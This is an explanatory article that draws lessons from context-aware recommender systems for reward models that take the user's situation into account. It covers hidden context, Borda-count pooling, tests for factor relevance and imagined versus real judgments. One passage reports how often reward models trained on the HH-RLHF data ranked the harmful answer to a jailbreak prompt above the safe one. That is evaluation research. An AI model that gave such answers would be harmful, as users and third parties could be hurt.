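# Lessons from context-aware recommendation for situation-sensitive reward modeling

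## How recommender systems and reward models treat context

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like an item, such as a film or a restaurant, and uses that prediction to decide what to show. A reward model does a related job for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It takes a user's request (the prompt) and a candidate response, and scores the response. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model to produce responses that score well. Both learn from records of what people preferred, and these records usually omit something that mattered to the choice. A diner who wants a quiet room for a date wants something else when out with coworkers. A doctor and a patient can type the same medical question and need different answers.

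Context means facts about the situation, beyond the prompt or the item itself, that can change which option a person prefers. A context factor is a single dimension of context, such as the weather or the user's expertise, and a contextual condition is a value that factor can take, such as "rain" or "novice". Recommender researchers have worked with context since the early 2000s, but reward modeling researchers took it up late. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) still found little published research on how well language models judge preferences in a stated context, although chatbot makers were already supplying context through the "system prompt", a standing instruction that precedes the conversation.

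### The rating function and its extension by context

A standard recommender estimates a function of two arguments, R: Users × Items → Ratings, from records of the form (user, item, rating). Each user has rated only a small fraction of the catalog, so the recommender has to predict the missing ratings. Gediminas Adomavicius and Alexander Tuzhilin added context as a third argument. *Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (2011), by Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues, gives the extended function as R: Users × Items × Contexts → Ratings. Each record now also includes the context, for example that the user rated the film on a Saturday. A recommender is context-aware if its predictions depend on all three arguments.

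They extend the two-argument function because it mixes evidence that should be kept separate. If someone buys books for a child one week and for work the next, one week's purchases may predict nothing about the other's. Adapting to context is different from personalization, and a system can do either without the other. For example, a travel app might recommend a museum to every visitor when it rains, while a shop might base its recommendations on each customer's taste, whatever the occasion.

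The formula leaves open where context enters and how much of it the system observes. A designer can use context to select the training data (pre-filtering), to adjust finished predictions (post-filtering) or as an input to the model (contextual modeling). A handbook chapter of the same title, *Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (2022), still follows this division. Adomavicius and colleagues also classify systems by whether they observe the relevant factors fully, partly or not at all, and by whether the set of factors stays the same over time. Most of the work they reviewed covered the easiest case, in which the list of factors is fixed and their values are fully known. A clothing shop, for instance, might record only the time, the purpose of the purchase and the shopper's companion, and keep that list for as long as the system runs.

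Even in that case, the designer has to name the factors before seeing which ones matter, and it is hard to know in advance whether, for example, a diner's attire affects the choice of restaurant. Old data often lack any context. Hardly anyone will rate the same film several times under different conditions, so each added factor makes the data sparser, meaning that a larger share of user, item and context combinations have no judgment.

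### Dourish's two views of context

Paul Dourish made a more basic criticism of the fixed list in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, a paper about computers built into everyday objects and places. He argued that engineers had taken the idea of context from sociology and changed its meaning. He called their version representational and found four assumptions in it: context is information that a system can encode, a designer can say in advance what counts as context for a given application, what counts does not vary from one occasion to the next, and context is separable from the activity within it.

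Dourish rejects all four in his own, interactional view. Whether something is context depends on its relation to a particular activity. The scope of context shifts as the activity goes on, context belongs to the particular occasion, and the activity itself produces it. He gives the example of two people talking about a book. The place where they are talking is background until one of them says that it is too public and they should move, which makes the place the topic.

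Chat with a language model works in much the same way. A user's profession is context until the user writes "I'm a nurse", which makes it part of the prompt and available to any reward model. Similarly, Adomavicius and colleagues describe a conversational restaurant recommender that infers partway through a dialogue that the user is on a date and then excludes noisy places.

Dourish held that the two views are incompatible. The recommender field mostly adopted the representational view anyway, because a designer can record a fixed list of factors, train on it and test whether it helps. His objection still serves as a warning that any list drawn up beforehand will miss some of what matters on a given occasion.

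### Preference pairs and reward models

People are much better at recognizing a good response than at specifying one (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*), so reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which produces a preference pair.

To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

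P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The function on the right is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of about 2.2 points gives 0.9. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing the sum, over all the pairs, of log(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A pair adds 0.05 to this sum if the model scores the chosen response three points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores it three points lower.

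A second round of training then uses the finished reward model to teach the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. β sets how strongly training favors high scores.

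*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this template of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and optimizing against it as still in use, though the form of the reward model is less fixed than it was. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that might leak private information, the reward model is a language model. It writes a short line of reasoning, labels each response as leaking or not, and gives a preference between −2 and +2, which serves as the reward in training.

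The standard notation for the reward, r(prompt, response), has no term for the situation, just as Users × Items had none. A context-aware reward model takes a description of the context as a third input.

### Where the two fields match and where they differ

| Recommendation | Reward modeling |
|---|---|
| User | The person asking, or an annotator who judges in that person's place |
| Item | A response to a given prompt |
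| Rating | A comparison between two responses |
| Context | The situation in which someone asks |

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence explicitly. It starts from collaborative ranking, a recommender technique that infers each person's full ranking from a few comparisons by pooling what similar people chose, and applies it to language models by treating each prompt-response pair as an item. The match in the first row of the table is imperfect, because the person who rates a film has normally watched it for their own reasons, while an annotator is often guessing what somebody else needs.

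Recommender systems and reward models differ in three important ways. The first is that prompts rarely repeat, whereas many people rate the same film. In the MovieLens data that GroupLens publishes, 200,948 users gave 32,000,204 ratings to 87,585 films, or about 365 ratings per film. A recommender can use a film's own ratings to estimate how it fares on weekdays and on weekends, but a reward model can't make that kind of comparison for a prompt that occurs only once. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 such contests from 2024 and finds that roughly 75% of each day's prompts resemble no prompt from an earlier day. Many of the repeats are greetings, or stock puzzles that people use to test chatbots. Repeated judgments of one prompt exist mainly where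 somebody has paid for them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gathered 233,319 comparisons in five countries and arranged for at least ten people to judge the same set of responses in 2,582 cases.

A reward model can make up for this because it takes the text of a response as input. The simplest recommender identifies a film only by a number in a table and learns about it from its ratings. No such table could hold all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces and a limit of 2,048 of them per response, Bose and colleagues count 32,000 to the power 2,048 possible items, so they replace the table with a function that computes scores from the text. Such a function can score a response that nobody has judged, and it can in principle take in a description of a situation that nobody has recorded before. But because all the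 scores depend on the same parameters, fitting one comparison disturbs the fit to others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a linear reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

The last difference is that a recommender uses the score to sort an existing catalog, while RLHF uses it as a training target and changes the language model until its output scores well. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) isolates the effect by using one scorer in both ways. When the scorer ranked the catalog for each test user in the Beauty dataset, 3,407 different products came first for at least one user. A language model trained on the same scorer's scores collapsed onto a much narrower selection, whereas training on random rewards barely changed the variety. So the scorer contained information about individual users,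 but training against it failed to pass that information on to the language model.

### What happens when context is left out

Pitis and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators on preference pairs at about 65%, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the disagreement is noise around a common opinion. Alternatively, the annotators may have had different situations in mind, or been in different situations themselves.

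*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotations but is not given to the reward model. The term is broader than context as used above because it also includes the annotator's identity, lapses of judgment and differences in the labeling instructions.

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask a certain question are novices and 40% are experts, but the preference labels don't record which group each person belongs to. Novices prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and experts prefer A with probability 0.01. The share of labels that favor A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.544, and a reward model fitted to the pooled labels scores A 0.18 points higher than B.

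The result reverses if scores are computed for each group separately and then averaged, instead of being computed from the pooled labels. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score difference of 2.197 in favor of A, and a probability of 0.01 to a difference of 4.595 in favor of B. The average over all askers is 0.6 × 2.197 − 0.4 × 4.595 = −0.52, which puts B ahead even though the people and their preferences are the same.

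Training can magnify a difference in reward. If β is 10 and the language model initially gives A and B equally often, A's lead of 0.18 points is enough for the trained model to give A about 85% of the time, to experts and novices alike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled computation follows the Borda count, a voting method named after Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it, and the highest total wins. For responses, the Borda count of A is the average probability that A wins a comparison against the alternatives. The proof relies on the fact that, at the optimum of the Bradley–Terry fit, each response's average predicted win probability equals its average observed win rate (exactly so without the small regularizing term that the theorem also allows for). Since the predicted average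 rises with the response's own score, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

With two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it may not be. Suppose the novices and experts also compare a response C, which both groups score three points below B. Pooled labels still favor A over B by 0.544 to 0.456, but B beats C 95% of the time, while A beats C only 66% of the time. B's average win rate is therefore 0.70, against 0.60 for A, and the reward model ranks B first. If C were instead three points below A for both groups, A would stay ahead. The order of A and B thus depends on which other responses the developer shows the annotators.

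The Borda count also discards most of the information about strength of preference, because within each context it counts only how many alternatives a response beats. If the experts' probability of preferring A fell from 0.01 to 0.001, their score difference would grow from 4.6 to 6.9, but the pooled share would fall only from 0.544 to 0.540. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. The majority slightly prefers not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. A chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons learns to leave it out.

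The example does not show that the average score is the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The units are also a problem, because a Bradley–Terry difference measures how consistently a group chooses, not how much the choice matters. Experts may consistently choose B because it is obviously better to them, even if little depends on the choice. The example shows only that someone has to decide how to weigh novices against experts, and that pooling sets those weights without anyone having considered them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

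The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and an unconstrained score for every response. Departures from it change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several annotators' votes to a majority label, which produces the Copeland rule, where responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Neither variant would help the experts, since the majority prefers A.

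The effect also appears in real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the more harmless one, and an ordinary reward model is trained without a record of which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts built to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The combined model was better at judging helpfulness than the harmlessness model, which did no better than chance, but nobody had chosen 25% as an acceptable rate of error on jailbreaks.

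A better pooling method cannot fully fix this, because the labels lack the necessary information. If a population had no groups and everyone preferred A with probability 0.544, its pooled labels would look exactly like those of the novices and experts, but A would have the higher average score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user and calculates how badly real users can fare when a model serves that user instead. If each person supplies one anonymous comparison, then for any method there are populations in which the best achievable average utility is about β/2 times what the method delivers, where β now measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. For RLHF, the worst-case factor is at least twice as large, and it can grow exponentially in β when training penalizes drift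 from the starting model.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, a record linking just two comparisons to the same annotator is enough to identify the types of people in the population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that with anonymous labels, training can recover at most one set of preferences exactly, however the developer selects the questions. If the developer can weight labels by individual, training can recover any weighted average of the population's preferences.

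Recording the context helps more, because the reward model no longer has to compromise. If each label in the example were marked "novice" or "expert", the model could learn both score differences and favor A for one group and B for the other. The probability that an asker gets the response they would have chosen would rise from 0.544 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.936, provided that the system can tell whether the asker is a novice or an expert when the question arrives.

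## Choosing which facts about the situation to use

A designer could record almost anything about a situation, but each fact takes effort to collect, and many make no difference to what people prefer. In 2011, Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci objected in *Context Relevance Assessment for Recommender Systems* that recommender research took the importance of context for granted. They noted that attempts to show that a condition influenced ratings had often failed, or had worked only with features that obviously correlate with the rating itself.

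Recording every fact about the situation and deciding later which ones matter soon leads to a shortage of data. CoMoDa, a dataset of film ratings, covers twelve contextual factors, including season, weather and mood. RecSysWiki's *LDOS Comoda* lists between two and seven values for each factor. That makes 5.9 million possible combinations, but the dataset has only 2,098 ratings.

### Asking people which factors matter

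The easiest approach is to ask people which facts matter before collecting any ratings. Baltrunas and colleagues built a web form in which people imagined planning a day in the Italian city of Bolzano. The form named a type of place, such as a spa, and then a condition, such as a cold day, and people marked whether the condition would have a positive, negative or neutral influence on their decision to go. Thirty-three participants, mostly from computer science departments, gave 1,524 responses about 14 factors and ten types of place. The form didn't ask how strong the influence was, because people tend to exaggerate the importance of a situation they only imagine.

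To rank the factors, they measured how much knowing a factor reduces the uncertainty about the answer. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of positive, negative and neutral answers, the entropy is

H(I) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃).

It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and largest when the answers are evenly spread. Next, split the answers by the factor's conditions, compute the entropy within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its size. This gives H(I | C), the uncertainty that remains once the condition is known. The reduction, H(I) − H(I | C), is called the mutual information of answer and factor. It cannot exceed H(I), so dividing by H(I) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

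U = (H(I) − H(I | C)) / H(I).

U is 1 if the condition settles the answer, and 0 if the answers have the same distribution under every condition.

The same formula works for preference pairs, with the label in place of the answer. In the earlier example of novices and experts, 54.4% of the pooled labels favor response A, and their entropy is 0.994 bits. Novices, who make up 60% of askers, prefer A with probability 0.9, so their labels have an entropy of 0.469 bits. Experts prefer A with probability 0.01, so their labels have an entropy of 0.081 bits. The weighted average entropy is 0.6 × 0.469 + 0.4 × 0.081 = 0.314 bits. This gives U = (0.994 − 0.314) / 0.994 = 0.68, so knowing the asker's expertise removes about two thirds of the uncertainty about the label.

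A longer article on the same survey, by Baltrunas, Ludwig and colleagues (2011), in *Context relevance assessment and exploitation in mobile recommender systems*, gives U for every factor and type of place. These are six of the ten types:

| Type of place | Factors with the highest U | Factor with the lowest U |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | distance 1.00, time available 0.47, knowledge of the area 0.47 | budget 0.05 |
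| Museum | distance 1.00, budget 0.47 | mood 0.12 |
| Spa | distance 1.00, knowledge of the area 0.61 | day of the week 0.00 |
| Music event | crowdedness 0.77, day of the week 0.67 | weather 0.08 |
| Theater event | time available 0.77, time of day 0.61 | transport 0.07 |
| Cycling | budget 0.66, time available 0.66 | distance 0.00 |

Distance ranked first for seven of the ten types of place and last for cycling. Means of transport and the goal of the trip scored low for nearly every type. A designer who used the same ranking for every type would therefore ask cyclists about distance, which gave no information about their answers in this survey.

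These values are less reliable than they look because they rest on few answers. The 14 factors have about 50 conditions between them, so each pairing of a condition with a type of place received about three answers. If people answered yes or no by flipping a coin, three times under each of two conditions, U would still average 0.20, because samples that small often differ by chance. Transport averages 0.19 across the ten types of place and travel goal 0.21, about what chance alone could produce. Distance has only two conditions, "near by" and "far away", so each of its scores of 1.00 rests on roughly six answers. A simple safeguard is to shuffle the conditions among the answers many times, recompute U after each shuffle, and trust a factor only if its real U exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

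The follow-up gives another reason for caution. Baltrunas and colleagues asked 20 residents of Bolzano to rate 20 real places, first with no context and then under three imagined conditions. They drew factors in proportion to U, so most of the ratings tested factors that had ranked high in the survey. As expected, ratings for castles fell from 3.8 to 2.5 on the five-point scale when the castles were far away, and ratings for museums rose from 3.0 to 3.8 when it rained. But the statistically strongest effect for museums came from mood, which had ranked last of all 14 factors for them. Imagining being sad lowered the rating from 2.8 to 1.6. A survey like this is useful for deciding which factors to try first, but a low score is weak grounds for discarding one.

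### Testing recorded judgments for an effect

A designer who already has some ratings with context can test directly which contextual factors help predict them. *Selective contextual information acquisition in travel recommender systems* (Braunhofer and Ricci, 2017) describes a 2012 comparison by Ante Odić and co-workers of statistical detection with asking users. They had real film ratings and a survey in which people judged how much each condition influenced them. Statistical detection picked better factors for predicting ratings than the users' own opinions did.

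*Impact of the Context Relevancy on Ratings Prediction in a Movie-Recommender System*, by Odić, Tkalčič and colleagues, describes the group's method and applies it to another film collection, MovieAT. MovieAT has 1,465 ratings on a 13-point scale from 84 people, with six recorded facts: the month, the year, the day of the week, who the viewer watched with, whether it was the opening weekend, and whether the viewer would recommend the film. For each fact, the group tabulated the ratings, with one row per rating value and one column per condition, and tested whether ratings and conditions were independent.

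The usual tests often did not apply. Analysis of variance compares average ratings across conditions, but it assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, and these did not. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the count in each cell with the count expected under independence, and it becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below five. Month alone produces a grid of 156 cells. Odić and colleagues therefore used the Freeman–Halton test, which calculates exact probabilities and works on sparse grids. Company (p = 0.01), day of the week (0.02), opening weekend and willingness to recommend (both below 0.01) were significant at the 0.05 level, but month (0.15) and year (0.10) were not.

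A factor can fail the test because it is irrelevant or because there is too little data. To tell these apart, they also calculated the test's power, which is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Detecting a fairly small effect with a power of 0.95 required 365 ratings for a factor with three values and 710 for one with twelve. MovieAT had enough ratings, so they could treat month and year as irrelevant.

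They then predicted ratings with the relevant factors, the irrelevant ones, all six, or none. In one version of the predictor, which used context to adjust the estimate for each film, every use of context made predictions worse. Even the relevant factors didn't help, because the average film had fewer than eight ratings, too few to support the adjustments. The other version used context to adjust the estimate for each user, who had given 17 ratings on average. In this version, the relevant factors improved predictions, while the irrelevant factors, and all six together, made them worse. Braunhofer and Ricci report a similar finding by the same group on CoMoDa, where using only the relevant factors made predictions more accurate.

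However, one of the four "relevant" factors, whether the viewer would recommend the film, undermines the MovieAT result. It is practically a second rating, and nobody knows it before the film is over. Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci had complained about this kind of feature, and some of the improvement may come from it. CoMoDa has similar fields for the viewer's dominant emotion and the emotion at the end. In reward modeling, the equivalent mistake would be to treat the user's thanks, or a follow-up complaint, as part of the situation. Such facts may predict the label very well, but they don't exist yet when the reward model has to score a response.

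The test also doesn't account for who gave each rating. If generous raters go to the cinema on Saturdays, the day of the week will look relevant even if it changes nobody's opinion. A factor may also matter at only one of its values. In the Bolzano ratings of Baltrunas and colleagues, crowding lowered the scores of walking paths, but no other level of crowdedness had a significant effect. Odić, Tkalčič and Košir later looked for relevant conditions as well as relevant factors, which requires many more tests.

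### Choosing what to ask in each case

All the methods so far produce one list of factors for everyone, or at best one for each type of item. In 2015, Braunhofer, Fernández-Tobías and Ricci, in *Parsimonious and Adaptive Contextual Information Acquisition in Recommender Systems*, proposed choosing separately for each person and item. They worked on South Tyrol Suggests, a phone app that recommends places to visit in northern Italy. It uses 14 factors:

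- Seven that the app finds out by itself: weather, temperature, season, time of day, weekday or weekend, distance and crowdedness.
- Seven that the user has to enter: budget, companions, feelings, travel goal, means of transport, knowledge of the area and length of stay.

Filling in 14 screens for every rating is too much to ask, so the app needs to pick a few.

The Largest Deviation rule uses the recommender's own predictions. Suppose Alice is about to rate skiing. The system predicts her rating without any context, say 3.5, and then her rating in sunny weather, say 5. Because predictions are more reliable for conditions that occur often in the data, the system multiplies the absolute difference by the share of ratings recorded in sunny weather. If that share is 20%, the impact of sunshine is 0.2 × |5 − 3.5| = 0.3. The system repeats this for rain, snow and the other kinds of weather, and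 averages the impacts to score weather as a factor. It scores every other factor the same way and asks Alice about those with the highest scores.

Averaging the impacts penalizes factors with many values. If every rating records the weather, the shares of the different kinds of weather add up to one, so the sum of their impacts is already the average change in the prediction. Averaging then divides this sum by the number of values. Weather has six values in the app and "weekday or weekend" has two, so weather has to change predictions three times as much to get the same score. Summing the impacts instead would remove the penalty.

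To test the rule, Braunhofer and colleagues used CoMoDa to simulate collecting ratings. They trained a recommender on a quarter of the ratings, set another quarter aside for testing, and treated the remaining half as new ratings. For each new rating, the rule selected one to four factors, and the recommender learned from the rating and the values of those factors only. They repeated the simulation with 20 random divisions of the data and compared Largest Deviation with three statistical methods, including mutual information and the Freeman–Halton test.

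With up to three factors, Largest Deviation gave significantly more accurate predictions and better recommendations than the other three methods. With four, its error rose notably, and beyond four the methods hardly differed. When Braunhofer and Ricci repeated the experiment, the error rose at four factors again, but the difference was neither large nor statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that most of the benefit came from the first few factors than to treat three as a special limit.

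Choosing factors at random also worked surprisingly well. Braunhofer and colleagues suggested this was because every factor has the same chance of being picked, which lets the recommender better explore the effects of individual conditions. They considered random choice impractical because it leads to pointless questions, such as asking about the user's budget for a place that is free to visit, and proposed mixing a little randomness into another rule. The 2017 experiments did not include random choice, so they do not show whether Largest Deviation would have beaten it on the app's own data.

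The app's data offer one more argument for the rule, though it is weaker than it first appears. Users of the first version had filled in about 1.5 of the 14 factors per rating, so a factor picked at random would have had a value about 11% of the time. When Largest Deviation selected one factor, the rating contained a value for it 16% of the time, more often than with the statistical methods. Braunhofer and Ricci took this as a sign that the rule finds the factors that users themselves think relevant. But the rule gives more weight to conditions that appear often in the data, so it was bound to favor factors that users often fill in.

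### Selecting factors for a reward model

A developer of a reward model can combine these methods by listing many candidate facts, testing them on a small set of judgments, and collecting only the useful ones on a large scale. The domain and the stakes may be good ones to start with, based on a study of conversational recommenders. In *Recommendation-as-Experience*, Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 168 people how important it would be to them that a recommender explain the options, offer variety, and respond to their feelings. The questions covered ten domains, from dining to finance, and compared low stakes, such as a casual $10 purchase, with high stakes, such as a $1,000 investment. The share of people who rated explanation as important rose from 9% at low stakes to 42% at high stakes. The domain and the value of the item together explained 39% of the variance in the ratings,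 while the users' characteristics explained 7%.

So a reward model might benefit more from information about the stakes than from the user's age or gender. The domain is usually clear from the prompt, but the stakes often are not. Someone who asks how to word an email may be writing to a friend or to a court. The study is clearly a limited guide, however, because the situations were imaginary, nobody chose between actual responses, and each person saw the low and high stakes as an explicit contrast, which invites different answers. The "user characteristics" were age, gender and experience with such systems, which are poor indicators of individual taste. Taste did matter in Bolzano, where Baltrunas and colleagues found that, compared with predicting each place's average rating, context alone cut prediction error by 2.1%, learning each person's taste cut it by 6.6%, and the two together cut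 it by 11.9%. A weak result for demographic traits is therefore not evidence against learning individual preferences.

**Measure the score difference.** Largest Deviation looks at the predicted rating of one item, but a reward model's scores mean something only in comparison. Baltrunas and colleagues made a similar point about recommendation: learning that people rate everything higher on sunny days can improve predicted ratings, but it leaves the ranking unchanged. The quantity to watch is

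D(c) = r(prompt, A, c) − r(prompt, B, c),

the lead of response A over response B in context c, compared with the lead when the model receives no context. In the example, A leads by 0.18 points without context and by 2.20 for novices, and trails by 4.60 for experts. The lead therefore moves by 2.02 points for novices and 4.77 for experts, or 3.1 points on average over all askers.

A large change in the reward when a factor changes shows that the model is sensitive to that factor, but doesn't show that people's preferences depend on it. A reward model built on a language model reacts to nearly any text in its input, and may have learned a stereotype about, for example, what older users want. The developer therefore needs some human judgments with the factor recorded. One check is to train the model on some of these judgments, then see whether it predicts the rest better with the true values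 of the factor than with shuffled ones. Shuffling within each annotator's judgments keeps differences between annotators from being mistaken for effects of the situation.

**Significance tests should account for the number of factors tested.** If a developer tests 40 useless factors at the 0.05 level, two will appear significant on average, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. Mahmud and colleagues tested 30 correlations for each user trait and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those kept. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its place in the order, and keeps that one and all before it. After this correction, age had no significant effect in any domain.

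From the Bolzano ratings, Baltrunas and colleagues list 26 effects with p-values below 0.05, across four types of place. If they tested about 50 conditions for each type, or some 200 in all, chance alone would produce about ten such effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction keeps 13 of the 26. It drops the effect of rain on museums (p = 0.034), which is probably real. Because the correction removes some true effects, the remedy is to collect more judgments on the doubtful factors before dropping them. A developer can also reduce the number of tests by choosing a short list of plausible factors in advance.

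**Ask only when the answer could change the choice.** Even a factor that passes every test is not always worth a question to the user. Neither U nor the movement of the score difference settles this, because a factor can affect how strongly people prefer A without ever making B the better choice. Consider two variations on the example:

| Situation | U | Askers suited without asking | Askers suited after asking |
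|---|---|---|---|
| 40% experts, who prefer A with probability 0.01 | 0.68 | 54.4% | 93.6% |
| 40% experts, who prefer A with probability 0.60 | 0.12 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 2% experts, who prefer A with probability 0.01 | 0.12 | 88.2% | 90.2% |

The last two rows have the same U. In the second row, A is the better choice for both groups, so asking gains nothing. In the third row, the answer matters a lot to a few people, and asking raises the share of askers who get the response they prefer by two percentage points. The gain from a question is the average success of the best choice for each possible answer, minus the success of the best single choice made without asking. This gain is above zero only if some answer would change the choice.

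The gain from asking also depends on the information the system already has. With the preferences in the first row, B becomes the better guess once the probability that the user is an expert exceeds 45%, and asking is most useful near that point. If a developer considers asking worth the interruption only when it adds at least five percentage points, the chatbot should ask when the probability of an expert is between about 5% and 94%. If the user has mentioned working as a nurse, the probability for a medical question may already be above that range, and the chatbot can answer directly.

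Unlike a film recommender, a chatbot can write one response for both groups. If a plain summary followed by technical detail suited 85% of novices and 85% of experts, asking would gain 9 percentage points instead of 39. Developers should therefore compare asking a question with giving the best answer that doesn't need one before they build the question into the system.

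## Collecting preferences in real and imagined situations

Once a developer has a short list of factors, they need judgments labeled with those factors. They can ask people who are in the situation, ask people to imagine it, infer judgments from what people do, or have a language model produce them.

| Source of judgments | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People in the situation | Waiting for the situation, or creating it | Too few judgments, especially for rare situations |
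| People imagining the situation | An ordinary survey | People answer from their idea of the situation |
| Situation inferred from behavior | Very little per judgment, once logging exists | The wrong situation attached to a judgment |
| Judgments generated by a model | Computing time, and people to check the output | Stereotyped answers that vary too little |

Researchers often use imagined situations because real ones are hard to arrange. A tourist can't compare visiting a museum with and without children until they have done both. Baltrunas and colleagues asked people to imagine the conditions, and got 1,272 ratings of places in Bolzano from only 20 residents. They acknowledged that ratings given after a real visit might differ, but people who tried a travel app built on these ratings preferred it to a similar app that ignored context.

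### Real hunger and imagined hunger

Chihiro Ono, Hideki Asoh and their co-workers in Japan measured the difference directly. They were developing a phone service to recommend dishes at a food court, taking into account how hungry and tired the customer was and how hot the day was. Collecting real judgments for one such situation would have required making people tired and hungry and gathering them on a hot day. Ono, Takishima and colleagues (2008), in *Context-Aware Users' Preference Models by Integrating Real and Supposed Situation Data*, therefore combined a few real judgments with many imagined ones, which made their predictions of food preferences significantly more precise.

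The next step was to ask the same people the same questions in both conditions. Ono, Takishima and colleagues (2009), in *Context-Aware Preference Model Based on a Study of Difference*, kept hunger as the only factor, because an internet survey reaches people at every stage between meals. They defined three states by the time since the last meal: full (up to two hours), normal (three to five hours) and hungry (more than six hours).

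Ono and colleagues ran two surveys about a week apart in December 2008. In each, participants rated five dishes in the state they were really in, then rated dishes while imagining each of the other two states. The scale had three points, from "not satisfied at all" to "very satisfied". In the second survey, participants had to be in a different real state from the first. Someone who was hungry the first time and full the second therefore gave both real and imagined ratings for each of those states. The first survey had 746 participants, 268 of whom took the second. After unreliable respondents were removed, 212 people and 2,120 matched pairs of ratings remained, ten per person.

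| Difference between the two ratings | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Imagined rating higher by two points | 11% |
| Imagined rating higher by one point | 18% |
| No difference | 55% |
| Real rating higher by one point | 12% |
| Real rating higher by two points | 4% |

The ratings differed in 45% of the pairs, and the imagined rating was higher almost twice as often as the real one. Imagined ratings were 0.20 points higher on average, a difference Ono and colleagues found significant at the 1% level. Ten pairs from one person are not ten independent observations, but even in the worst case, where they provide only as much information as one pair, the average difference would still be about 3.2 standard errors from zero.

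Some of the 45% may reflect random changes in people's answers rather than a difference between real and imagined situations. The real and imagined ratings in a pair always came from different surveys, and people's answers change from one week to the next. People may also have been tired, since each rating came with 19 questions about the reasons for it, or 300 answers about food per survey. Random changes should go up as often as down, so they can't explain why 29% of pairs differed in one direction and only 16% in the other, but they could explain much of the remaining difference.

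Each participant had one remaining state, which they imagined in both surveys. The share of those answers that changed would measure how inconsistent people are when the situation stays the same. Ono and colleagues used these ratings to train their model but did not report that share.

### Whether people exaggerate

Baltrunas and colleagues later cited the study as showing that people tend to exaggerate the importance of a context they only imagine. Higher ratings for imagined meals do not by themselves show this. If imagining a meal added 0.20 points to every dish in every state of hunger, hunger would affect ratings exactly as much in imagination as in reality.

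Exaggeration means that the gap between two situations grows when people imagine them. Let S stand for the average imagined rating of a dish and R for the average real one. Then

exaggeration = [S(hungry) − S(full)] − [R(hungry) − R(full)].

A positive value means that imagined hunger raises a dish's rating more than real hunger does. The signs reverse for a dish that people like less when hungry. The 2009 paper reports neither bracket, although its data are enough to calculate both.

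Better support comes from Asoh's final report on the project, *想定状況データと現実状況データの融合による状況依存な嗜好モデリング* (2010; roughly, "context-dependent preference modeling by combining data from imagined and real situations"), in the Japanese grant database KAKEN. After further analysis of the food surveys, Asoh concluded that imagined situations tend to influence people in a more "ideal" way than real ones do. For example, people who imagine being full might turn down a beef bowl because they think a full person should not want one, but order it when they are actually full. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

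A general rise in ratings, the clearest finding of the food surveys, would not harm reward modeling because it cancels out in a preference pair. Exaggeration would not cancel out, because it changes the gap between the two responses' ratings. A reward model trained on exaggerated judgments would switch too readily from one kind of response to another when the context changes.

### Correcting imagined judgments

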